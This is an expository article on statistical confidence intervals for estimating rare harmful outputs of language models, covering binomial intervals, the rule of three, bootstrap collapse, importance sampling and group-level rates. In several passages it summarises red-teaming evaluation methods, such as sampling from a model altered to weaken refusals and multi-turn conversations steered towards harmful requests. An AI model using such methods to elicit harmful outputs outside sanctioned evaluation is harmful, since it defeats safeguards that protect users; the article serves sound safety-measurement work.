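# Confidence Intervals for Rare Harmful Outputs When Prompts Differ in Risk

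## What is measured and what an interval must cover

A large language model's output is partly random, so the model can refuse a prompt ninety-nine times and give dangerous instructions on the hundredth. To find out how often a model produces harmful outputs, safety evaluators send it a set of test prompts, sample one or more outputs for each, and have a judge (a person or another model) label every output as harmful or not. The fraction labeled harmful is an estimate of the model's failure rate. A confidence interval gives a range around that estimate to account for random variation in sampling.

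Textbook intervals work well for coin flips and opinion polls but less well for harmful outputs, which are so rare that even a large evaluation may record only a handful. The risk also differs enormously from prompt to prompt. A model may handle almost everything safely and still fail nearly every time on a few odd requests, or in one language that its safety training neglected. The average risk is then low even though most of the harm comes from a small part of use, and evaluators want intervals for that part as well as for the average. Much of the relevant theory comes from statistics and econometrics, where the units are hospitals, shops or mortgages, and researchers have tried only part of it on language models.

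### Two levels of chance

Chance affects the result twice, when the evaluator samples prompts from a larger collection and when the model samples outputs for each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call these the two axes of safety evaluation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They object that most existing work explores the prompts but takes only one or two outputs from each, although many prompts have a small but nonzero chance of failure.

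Call an output a *failure* if the judge labels it as showing the harmful behaviour under study. An evaluation has n prompts and m outputs per prompt, and Y_ij equals 1 if output j to prompt i is a failure and 0 if it is not. Each prompt has its own *failure probability*, p_i, the chance that one sampled output to it is a failure. The two levels are then

p_i ~ F (the evaluator draws a prompt)

Y_ij ~ Bernoulli(p_i) (the model samples an output)

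where F is the distribution of failure probabilities across the whole collection of prompts, and Bernoulli(p_i) is a coin flip that comes up "failure" with probability p_i. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, write the coin-flip level in just this way, with a condition that is easy to forget: p_i belongs to one model, one set of sampling settings and one judge. Change the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, and every p_i may move.

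The evaluator can't observe p_i directly, so they estimate it by dividing the number of failures among m outputs by m. The difference between this estimate, p̂_i, and p_i is *estimation noise*, which is large when m is small. For example, if p_i = 1% and m = 5, p̂_i is 0 about 95% of the time and at least 20% the rest of the time.

Averaging over many prompts tames this, but both levels of chance still feed into the error of the average. If μ̂ is the mean of the n estimates p̂_i, and the evaluator drew the prompts independently, then

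Var(μ̂) = [ Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / m ] / n

The term Var(p_i) comes from prompts differing in risk, and E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/m comes from sampling only m outputs for each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this decomposition to language-model evaluation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the prompt part "data noise" and the output part "prediction noise". Extra outputs per prompt reduce only the prediction noise, whereas extra prompts reduce both. In Miller's worked example, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one output per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and adding more outputs can't bring the total reduction above two thirds.

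### Four targets

The most common target is the *overall failure rate*. Suppose prompts fall into groups by topic, language or source, that group g makes up a share w_g of traffic, and that μ_g is the average p_i within the group. The overall rate is the weighted average

μ = Σ_g w_g μ_g

The *worst group's rate* uses the same ingredients but takes the largest:

μ_max = max_g μ_g

Two further targets describe the spread of p_i across prompts and need no groups. The *tail share* is the fraction of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold t:

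S(t) = P(p_i > t)

The *upper quantile* turns the question round. It fixes a small fraction α and asks how high a failure probability has to be before no more than that fraction of prompts exceed it:

q_α = the smallest x for which P(p_i > x) ≤ α

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use both the tail share and the quantiles, under other names. Their "behavior frequency" is the tail share, which suits cases where a prompt counts as dangerous only if it produces the behaviour routinely. They calculate it by finding the α at which the quantile q_α equals the threshold. The quantiles also give a rough idea of the highest risk to expect in a larger deployment. For example, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have about the value that 1 prompt in 10,000 exceeds.

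Two hypothetical populations show why one number is not enough. In the even population, every prompt fails 0.1% of the time. In the concentrated population, one prompt in a thousand always fails and the rest never do. Each population is divided into ten groups with equal traffic, and all the failing prompts in the concentrated population are in one group.

| Target | Even population | Concentrated population |
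|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tail share above a threshold of 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Upper quantile, α = 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Upper quantile, α = 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Worst group's rate | 0.1% | 1% |

The row for α = 1 in 100 is misleading. It makes the concentrated population look safer, because all of that population's risk lies in one prompt in a thousand, too small a share to affect the quantile. An upper quantile is informative only if α is smaller than the share of dangerous prompts, which the evaluator usually does not know.

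For someone who sends a thousand unrelated prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in both populations. The difference between the populations matters once people repeat and share prompts. In the concentrated population, anyone who finds a bad prompt can get the harmful output every time and share the prompt with others, but the developer also has a specific problem to find and fix. The even population has no especially risky prompts for users to exploit or the developer to address.

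With one output per prompt, no analysis can distinguish these populations, because each freshly drawn prompt yields a failure with probability 0.1% in both, so the data have the same distribution. Estimating the tail share or the upper quantile therefore requires repeated outputs or an assumption about the shape of F. Repeated outputs also make the standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error from sampling) differ between the two populations. With n = 1,000 and m = 1, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.1 percentage points in both. Raising m to 100 reduces it to 0.01 points in the even population but leaves it at 0.1 in the concentrated one, where further outputs from the same prompt add no information.

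Real models seem to be nearer the concentrated end. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, through the small model Gemma 3n E4B. The rate of unsafe outputs was 0.63% at both five and 150 outputs per prompt, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290. If every prompt had the same 0.63% risk, about 3,500 would be expected to fail at least once in 150 tries. Five outputs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed most of the prompts that could fail, which made up only about one in twenty of the total.

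### Coverage

A procedure for making intervals has 95% *coverage* if, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. Jerzy Neyman, who proposed confidence intervals on this basis, stressed that coverage describes a long run of intervals and never a single one, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. The interval from any one evaluation either contains the true rate or does not. The 95% figure is reliable only if the method's assumptions hold.

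The phrase "repetitions of the study" also doesn't specify what changes from one repetition to the next. *Tailored inference for finite populations* (2021) illustrates this with simulated hospitals. Intervals designed for a wider population of patients had 95% coverage on average over all the hospitals, but coverage was below 75% at 37 individual hospitals. If one of those hospitals repeated similar examinations, its intervals would continue to miss too often. An evaluator who reruns the same thousand prompts on each new model is in much the same position, since an unlucky selection of prompts affects every evaluation.

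A confidence interval loses coverage when its calculation holds fixed something that varies in practice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) points to prompt phrasing, temperature and the choice of judge model, which standard intervals ignore. Messing finds that the resulting under-coverage gets worse with more data. More data narrows the interval but does not reduce the ignored error.

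### Plug-in intervals

One family of intervals comes from formulas. Work out how the standard error depends on unknown quantities, replace those quantities by their estimates, and report

estimate ± 1.96 × estimated standard error

for 95% coverage, where 1.96 is the multiple that captures the middle 95% of a normal distribution. These are *plug-in intervals*. For the mean of n independently drawn prompts, Miller's standard error in the present notation is

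SE = √[ Σ_i (p̂_i − μ̂)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The interval doesn't require separate estimates of data noise and prediction noise, because the scatter of the p̂_i already includes both. The central limit theorem justifies this approach, because an average of many independent quantities has a nearly normal distribution.

Often the target is some function φ of an average. The *delta method* treats the curve as a straight line near the estimate, which gives, in one line,

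SE of φ(μ̂) ≈ |φ′(μ̂)| × SE of μ̂

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Suppose 25,000 prompts with one output each produce 25 failures, so that μ̂ = 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 points, and the evaluator wants the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 fresh requests. Here φ(μ) = 1 − (1 − μ)^1000, the estimate is 63%, and the delta method gives an interval from 49% to 78%. Converting the two ends of the interval for μ directly gives 46% to 75%. The gap between the answers is the price of replacing a curve by a line.

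Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, checked such intervals by simulation for online experiments at Microsoft. Across 10,000 simulated data sets of yes-or-no events, the nominal 95% interval for the relative change between two averages covered the true value 94.0% of the time with 20 observations per arm and 95.0% with 2,000. But the simulated events happened 50% or 60% of the time, and a normal approximation that works at those rates can be very inaccurate when the rate is one in a thousand.

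### Bootstrap intervals

The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with computation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the basic algorithm:

1. From the n units in the data, draw n at random with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the estimate on this redrawn sample.
3. Repeat, say 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed estimates as the ends of a 95% interval.

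The standard deviation of the recomputed estimates also serves as a standard error. Hesterberg considers 1,000 repetitions enough for rough work and 10,000 or more better when accuracy matters. The *parametric bootstrap* draws new samples from a fitted model instead of from the data.

Hesterberg points out that the bootstrap, like the formula methods, is a plug-in method. A formula substitutes an estimate for one unknown number, while the bootstrap substitutes the observed sample for the whole unknown population. The bootstrap therefore adds no information to the sample. Its recomputed estimates centre on the observed estimate rather than on the true value, and if the sample missed the dangerous prompts, every redrawn sample misses them too.

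The bootstrap is convenient because the same four steps apply to a mean, a quantile or a ratio without new algebra. Percentile intervals also carry over exactly through any increasing function, so the 49%-or-46% discrepancy above does not arise. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages and would keep it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. But Hesterberg reports trouble with quantiles and maxima, which seem to be such cases. For quantiles in small samples, the redrawn estimates jump between a few observed values. For the maximum of a sample, the bootstrap fails altogether, because a redrawn maximum can never exceed the observed one and, in a large sample, equals it about 63% of the time. This is nothing like how a maximum really varies from study to study.

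### What to redraw

The algorithm resamples "units", and several things in an evaluation could serve as the unit. Hesterberg's rule is to resample in the same way the original sample was drawn. Applying it requires deciding which source of random variation the interval should reflect.

Redrawing *outputs* keeps every prompt and resamples the m outputs within each. The interval then shows how far the estimate would move if the model responded to the same prompts again. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, use a formula to compute a standard error of this kind when they compare versions of a model. They hold the prompts and the scoring function fixed, and say they exclude variation from repeated calls to the judge. The bootstrap version understates the standard error by a factor of √((m − 1)/m), which is a problem when m is small. Hesterberg met the same effect in a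 British survey of welfare cheating with two people per stratum, where the factor was √(1/2). At m = 1 the factor is zero and the interval collapses to a point, because each prompt has only one output to redraw.

Resampling *prompts* keeps each prompt together with all its outputs. It shows how much the estimate would vary if another evaluator drew new prompts from the same source and sampled new outputs. For an average, the outputs need not be resampled as well, because the observed p̂_i already contain the output noise and resampling would count it twice. Broadwater and Broadwater use 2,000 prompt-level resamples for their intervals.

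The evaluator should resample whole groups when the groups are themselves a sample, such as a few languages chosen to represent many. If the product supports exactly those languages, the groups are fixed, and the evaluator should keep them all and resample prompts within each. With only five or six groups, resampling whole groups gives a poor estimate of the variation between them.

Pooling all n × m outputs and treating them as independent is wrong for a population of prompts, and Miller warns against it. In the concentrated population with 1,000 prompts and 100 outputs each, pooling gives a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, when the correct figure is 0.1.

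### The prompts tested and the prompts behind them

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from the concentrated population and gets none of the bad ones, which has a probability of 37%. All outputs are then harmless, however many the model produces, and an interval that allows only for output noise runs from 0 to 0. That interval is correct for the *fixed prompt set*, the 1,000 prompts tested, because their failure rate is zero, but it misses the 0.1% failure rate of the *prompt population* they came from.

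NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on the questions tested and "generalized accuracy" over the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Estimation and Inference for the τ-Quantile of Heterogeneous Individual-Specific Coefficients* (Galvao, Hounyo and Lin, 2026) applies the distinction to quantiles, splitting a quantile's error into a part from estimating the observed units and a part from having sampled those units. Wang argues that most evaluations are about the population, with exceptions such as a driving test whose questions are public. A list of known attacks that a model must resist before release would be another exception.

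Anyone estimating a rate for a population of prompts also has to specify the population. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use real traffic. They keep the opening of conversations with an earlier model and generate a new next reply. Public prompts are easier to obtain but come from a different population. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, with rates in its own production traffic. It called the agreement surprisingly good, and 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about eleven in either direction. An interval computed from the WildChat prompts alone does not account for this difference.

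## The failure rate of one group when failures are few or absent

The simplest case is one group of prompts and N independent outputs, of which the judge labels k as failures. The outputs may come from N prompts drawn at random from the group, one output each, and the rate to estimate is then the group's average, μ_g. Or they may all come from a single prompt, and the rate is that prompt's p_i. Either way k has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, so the same formulas serve for both. Below, p stands for whichever rate is at issue. (Pooled outputs from several prompts do not qualify, because they are not independent.)

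### Four intervals for a count

The *Wald interval* is the textbook plug-in interval. With p̂ = k/N, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √[ p̂(1 − p̂) / N ]

It takes the standard error from p̂, so an evaluation that happens to find too few failures also reports too small an error. The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but works out the standard error at each candidate value of p. It collects every p for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96,

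[ k + z²/2 ± z √( k(N − k)/N + z²/4 ) ] / (N + z²)

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* drops the normal approximation and uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Both limits are quantiles of beta distributions, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. If B(u; a, b) is the value that a beta variable with parameters a and b falls below with probability u, the interval runs

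from B(0.025; k, N − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, N − k)

with a lower limit of 0 when k = 0. Statisticians call it exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every p and every N. The price is that coverage often exceeds 95%, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

The fourth interval is Bayesian: it starts from a prior distribution for p and updates it with the data. If the prior is uniform, treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k + 1. The interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. The 95% is the probability that p lies in the interval, given the prior and the data. This differs from coverage, although one can also check the coverage of a Bayesian interval.

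For 3,000 outputs the methods give these nominal 95% intervals:

| Method | No failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.013% to 0.213% |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.233% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.128% | 0.034% to 0.294% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.123% | 0.021% to 0.292% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.001% to 0.123% | 0.036% to 0.292% |

The last three methods give nearly the same upper limit, and the first two give much lower ones. The Wald lower limit is negative here, as it is whenever there are between one and three failures, however large N is.

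### No failures in 3,000

A safety decision usually turns on how high the rate could be, so a one-sided bound is often more useful than an interval. At rate p, the chance of N outputs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

When an evaluation finds no failures in N trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. For N = 3,000 the bound is 0.1%. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 3.7 for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. If there are failures, the one-sided 95% bound is about 4.7/N for one, 6.3/N for two and 7.8/N for three. For any number of failures k, it is B(0.95; k + 1, N − k), the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. *Risk-certified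 prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this bound to the share of attacks missed by a guardrail, a model that screens for malicious requests. It excludes the examples used to generate candidate guardrail prompts, since a prompt tuned to those examples would miss a smaller share of them than of new ones.

Under this rule, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million outputs with no failures. A model whose true rate is half that limit would still produce at least one failure in 78% of such tests. To have a 90% chance of producing none, a model needs a true rate about 28 times lower than the limit being tested.

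A bound for a single output can also sound more reassuring than it is. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 outputs is 95%. Extending a bound from one attempt to many is harder still when a task has several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an AI agent attempts each milestone of a dangerous task separately and never succeeds (here, success is the harmful outcome). Suppose there are four milestones, with ten unsuccessful attempts at each, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts in deployment if failing a milestone sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent's chances at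 each milestone are no better in deployment than in the test, which the test does not check.

The Bayesian prior also matters most when there are no failures. With the uniform prior, the one-sided 95% limit for 0 in 3,000 is again 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, lowers it to 0.064%. A model with a true rate of 0.065% would have no failures in 14% of evaluations of this size, and the Jeffreys limit would then be too low. The uniform prior is the safer default here because its upper limit is almost the same as the exact one.

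### Why the bootstrap collapses

When all 3,000 outputs in a sample are harmless, every bootstrap resample contains only harmless outputs. Every bootstrap estimate of the failure rate is therefore zero, and the interval has zero width. The parametric bootstrap gives the same result because it simulates outputs from a model with a fitted failure probability of zero.

The bootstrap is still unreliable when there are only a few failures. When failures are rare and N is large, k approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count Np. The bootstrap draws new counts from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the observed k. Standard theory justifies this by holding p fixed and letting N grow, so that the count becomes large and the ratio of k to Np approaches 1. But if Np is 3, k can easily be 1 or 5, and the redrawn counts centre on that value rather than on 3.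 Sampling more outputs helps only to the extent that it produces more failures.

The same difficulty arises with other quantities at or near the edge of their permitted range. Donald Andrews gives a simple example in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap When a Parameter Is on the Boundary of the Parameter Space* (2000). The data come from a normal distribution whose mean cannot be negative, and the estimate of the mean is the sample average or zero, whichever is larger. If the true mean is zero, the estimate is exactly zero half the time. The bootstrap reproduces that proportion only if the sample average is zero. Few of the redrawn estimates are zero when the average is well above zero, and nearly all are when it is well below. A bigger sample does not remove the problem, because the average is still a random number of standard errors from zero. For failure rates, the problem arises when the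 rate is positive but so small that only a few failures are expected. If the rate were exactly zero, an interval from 0 to 0 would be correct.

Under a Poisson distribution, an evaluation with 3,000 outputs finds no failures 74% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. In those cases the Wald and bootstrap intervals contain only zero and miss the true rate, so their coverage is about 26%. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, Wald coverage rises to 80%, compared with 97% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper-Pearson.

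### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They measured each method's coverage at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

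With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval had 92.5% coverage, and it did worse on smaller datasets. The bootstrap interval also had coverage below 95%, even with 10,000 redraws per dataset. The Wilson and beta posterior intervals had close to 95% coverage at every dataset size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. In real data from a 15-question mathematics competition, the Wald and bootstrap intervals also had zero width for some models. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

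The experiment slightly favors the Bayesian interval, because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions and with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were then somewhat too wide on small datasets, but their coverage was generally still at least as good as that of Wald intervals.

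For harmful outputs, the larger gap is that none of the fixed rates is below 5%. A uniform draw falls below 1% only once in a hundred times, so rare events hardly affect the averages. The "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title is a rough guide to when the central limit theorem becomes safe, but it does not apply to rare failures either. Wald's 80% coverage above is for 3,000 outputs, with three expected failures. Its coverage depends on the expected number of failures, and it needs far more than three.

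The recommendation of Wilson also needs checking before it is applied to rare failures. Its two-sided interval can miss the true rate when that rate is very low. With 3,000 outputs and a true rate of 0.0058%, the whole interval lies above the true rate whenever there is at least one failure, which happens 16% of the time. That error overstates the risk, so a cautious evaluator may not mind it. The one-sided Wilson bound can understate the risk, which is worse. With z = 1.645, it gives 2.7/N when there are no failures, while the exact bound is 3/N, so its coverage can drop to about 93%. Clopper-Pearson's extra width is acceptable in an upper bound on a rare harm, particularly as it is slight when there are no failures.

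### Exact bounds on language models

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals in a method called C3LLM, which estimates the chance that a conversation ends with the model helping with something catastrophic, such as a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The main tests cover 68 scenarios, each with 100 related questions. The method builds conversations by drawing from these questions at random under various rules, some of which steer towards the harmful request or adapt to refusals. It samples 50 conversations for each scenario and rule, and GPT-4o judges the replies. Each whole conversation counts as one trial, so the binomial formula remains valid even though the turns within a conversation depend on one another.

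On cybercrime, the median interval for Amazon's Nova Premier ran from 0 to 7.1% under two of the four rules, which is the interval for 0 failures in 50 conversations. For DeepSeek-R1, the median interval under one rule ran from 72% to 94%. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is unsafe under a given rule, but they cannot bring the upper limit below 7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each scenario and rule. The bounds apply only to conversations that the rules generate, which may be more or less dangerous than those of actual attackers.

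Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the failure probability of a single prompt. Their experiments limit each method to 1,000 generated tokens (word fragments). This allows so few complete outputs that the Clopper-Pearson upper limits range from 4% to 28%, even with no observed failures. The 28% limit comes from only 11 outputs.

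Their own contribution is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of that output. The method searches for harmful outputs and adds up their probabilities. Its only possible error is to miss some harmful outputs, so the total cannot exceed the true failure probability, provided the judge is right and an output that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues. The bounds are no larger than about 1.3 in a million, and in most of the experiments the judge only checks for listed words. Still, a positive lower bound proves that the model can fail on a prompt where ordinary sampling found no failures.

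The range from one in a million to several percent is wide, and searching harder can raise only its lower end, because a search can find harmful outputs but cannot show that there are no others. The next method is meant to estimate where in this range the true probability lies.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a modified model that fails more often, then corrects for the modification. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives output y to a prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the modified model does. The evaluator draws m outputs from the modified model, has the judge label them, and computes

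p̂_i = (1/m) Σ_j w_j Y_j, where w_j = P(y_j) / Q(y_j)

The weight w_j is a likelihood ratio, so an output that the modified model produces a thousand times as often as the original does has a weight of one thousandth. Averaged over repeated runs, the estimate equals p_i exactly, provided the modified model can produce every harmful output that the original can. The evaluator needs the token probabilities of both models, which usually requires access to the original model's internals.

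Sampling from the modified model can require far fewer outputs. Suppose that harmful outputs to some prompt have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the modified one, and that each has the same weight, 0.0002. With 500 outputs from the modified model, the standard error is 4.5% of the true value. Direct sampling would need five million outputs to match that.

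The plug-in standard error is the standard deviation of the products w_j Y_j divided by √m, and the bootstrap redraws the same m products. Both work well in this example. Now add a second kind of harmful output, one that the modification makes *less* likely:

| Kind of harmful output | Original model | Modified model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
| Second kind | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |

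The true failure probability is now 0.1%, and nine tenths of it comes from the second kind. But in 95% of runs with 500 outputs, none of the second kind appears. The estimate is then about 0.01%, a tenth of the truth, and the reported standard error is so small that the interval extends only from about 0.009% to 0.011%. The bootstrap gives a similar interval, since it cannot redraw a weight that the sample does not contain. In the other 5% of runs, a weight of 9 appears and the estimate rises to about 1.8%, eighteen times the truth. A nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 5% of the time. The rare high estimates make the estimate right on average, but they also account for nearly all its variance. The true standard error is therefore about 900 times the one reported in a typical run, and nearly three times that of direct sampling with the same 500 outputs.

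This is a less obvious form of the collapse at zero failures. The evaluator has seen hundreds of failures and the interval looks precise, but the sample is missing the outputs that matter most. Even when the sample includes one output with a huge weight, the bootstrap is still erratic, because any given output is absent from 37% of the redrawn samples.

A standard precaution is to draw a fixed share a of the outputs from the original model and compute the weights for the mixture of the two models, so that no weight can exceed 1/a. If the original model produces some kind of harmful output that the modified model never produces, only the share a of the sample can reveal it. When none appears among m outputs, a guaranteed 95% upper bound on the rate of that kind is therefore about 3/(a × m). With m = 1,000 and a = 1/2, this is 0.6%, twice the bound from 1,000 outputs of the original model with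 no failures. Any upper bound below this requires assuming that the modified model fails in the same ways as the original.

### How well it works on language models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any added jailbreak (text designed to defeat a model's safeguards). They first drew 10,000 random reference outputs per request from each of five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6% of requests when they always chose the most probable next token. In the reference outputs, Llama failed at least once on 74% of requests and Qwen on 64%.

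They made the modified model by altering the original's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, and tuned the strength of the change on a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 outputs per request, the importance-sampling estimates mostly agreed with the 10,000-output reference estimates. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. For two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, importance sampling had a larger advantage where the fault was rarer.

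They guard against huge weights by blending the two models' probabilities at each token and by returning to the original model after an opening stretch. Blending keeps every weight finite, but weights can still be huge because an output's weight is a product over its tokens. If half of the blend comes from the original model, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the limit is 32 for an opening of five tokens and about 10³⁰ for one of 100. The early return to the original model therefore protects against huge weights more than the blending does.

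Angell and colleagues give no intervals for their estimates, so the coverage of such intervals on real models remains untested. The comparison with the references also omits every request with no failures among its 10,000 reference outputs. For Olmo-3-7B, that removes 82% of the requests, the ones with the rarest failures, where a missing weight would do the most harm. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 reference outputs with no failures could show only that such a probability is below 0.03%. Even with ten failures, the exact interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so some of the disagreement between the two methods must come from the references.

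They then asked what the estimates predict about requests outside the test. A language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, which often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They put 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts in an evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. If S(t) is the tail share above a threshold t, the chance that the riskiest of r new prompts exceeds t is

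1 − (1 − S(t))^r

With S(t) estimated from the evaluation set, the forecasts closely matched the deployment results. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than it sounds, because the split appears to have been random across rewordings. If so, practically every original request had versions on both sides, and the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. The forecast also fails when no evaluation prompt exceeds t, because it then predicts no risk for any r. By the rule of three, finding none above t among about 2,300 independent prompts is compatible with a tail share of 0.13%, which would give a 73% chance that at least one of the next thousand exceeds t. Researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for maxima, to try to extend such forecasts beyond the largest value observed.

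Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to turn harmful. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling. Outputs that share a beginning are not independent, so the binomial formulas do not apply, and the simplest way to get a trustworthy interval would be to repeat the whole procedure several times.

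### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant of the model, but without weights. They create a series of models between the variant and the original, the small Qwen 3 4B, and measure the failure rate where failures are common. Once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to the original model.

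Their test uses prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, on which the original model never failed in 100 outputs. The task is to distinguish prompts with at least one failure in 100,000 outputs from those with none. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it beat importance sampling. However, the importance sampling here drew from the less safe variant without the tuning and blending that Angell and colleagues used, so the result does not show which method is better when each is at its best.

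The 30-fold saving also concerns how well the method ranks prompts. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random prompt from the first set above a random prompt from the second. An estimator that put every probability a hundred times too low would get the same score, but an interval around its estimates would almost never contain the true probability.

One could compute an interval for the extrapolated rate by redrawing the failure counts at each intermediate model, refitting the line each time and taking percentiles of the results. Because failures are common at those models, this bootstrap interval would not collapse to zero width. But it would account for noise in the counts and not for any bend in the line. With 100 outputs at each point, the lowest rate that can enter the fit is 1%, so an estimate of 1 in 100,000 extends the line three orders of magnitude past the last data.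 Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. One could test the intervals directly by computing one for each prompt from a small number of outputs, repeating this with fresh outputs, and counting how often the interval contains the reference rate. Pernice and Aranguri's 100,000 reference outputs per prompt would allow this test, at least for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but neither they nor Angell and colleagues report one.

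## Combining groups: the overall rate and the worst group

Most evaluations cover several groups of prompts, and the group rates can be used to estimate both the overall rate and the worst group's rate. The overall rate is a weighted sum of the group rates. This is a smooth function, so a small error in any group's rate causes a proportionally small error in the total. The worst group's rate is the maximum of the group rates, which is not smooth where two groups tie for the highest rate, and the standard methods fail there.

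One example serves for both. An evaluator tests three groups with one output per prompt:

| Group | Share of traffic | Outputs | Failures | Estimated rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| B | 25% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| C | 5% | 200 | 8 | 4% | 7.1% |

The bounds in the last column are exact (Clopper-Pearson) and treat each group on its own.

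### The plug-in interval and the empty group

The estimated overall rate is 0.7 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.275%. Because the evaluator sampled the groups separately, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

Var(μ̂) = Σ_g w_g² μ_g(1 − μ_g) / n_g

where n_g is the number of outputs from group g. This is the *stratified variance*, after the survey term for groups sampled separately, strata. Replacing each μ_g by its estimate gives a standard error of 0.082 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.115% to 0.435%.

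Group A adds nothing to that standard error because its estimated rate is zero. If A's true rate were 0.1%, its upper bound in the table, A's term would raise the variance by a quarter, and the overall estimate would be 0.07 percentage points too low. A bootstrap that redraws outputs within each group also gives A a rate of zero in every resample, and its percentile interval for the overall rate runs from 0.125% to 0.45%.

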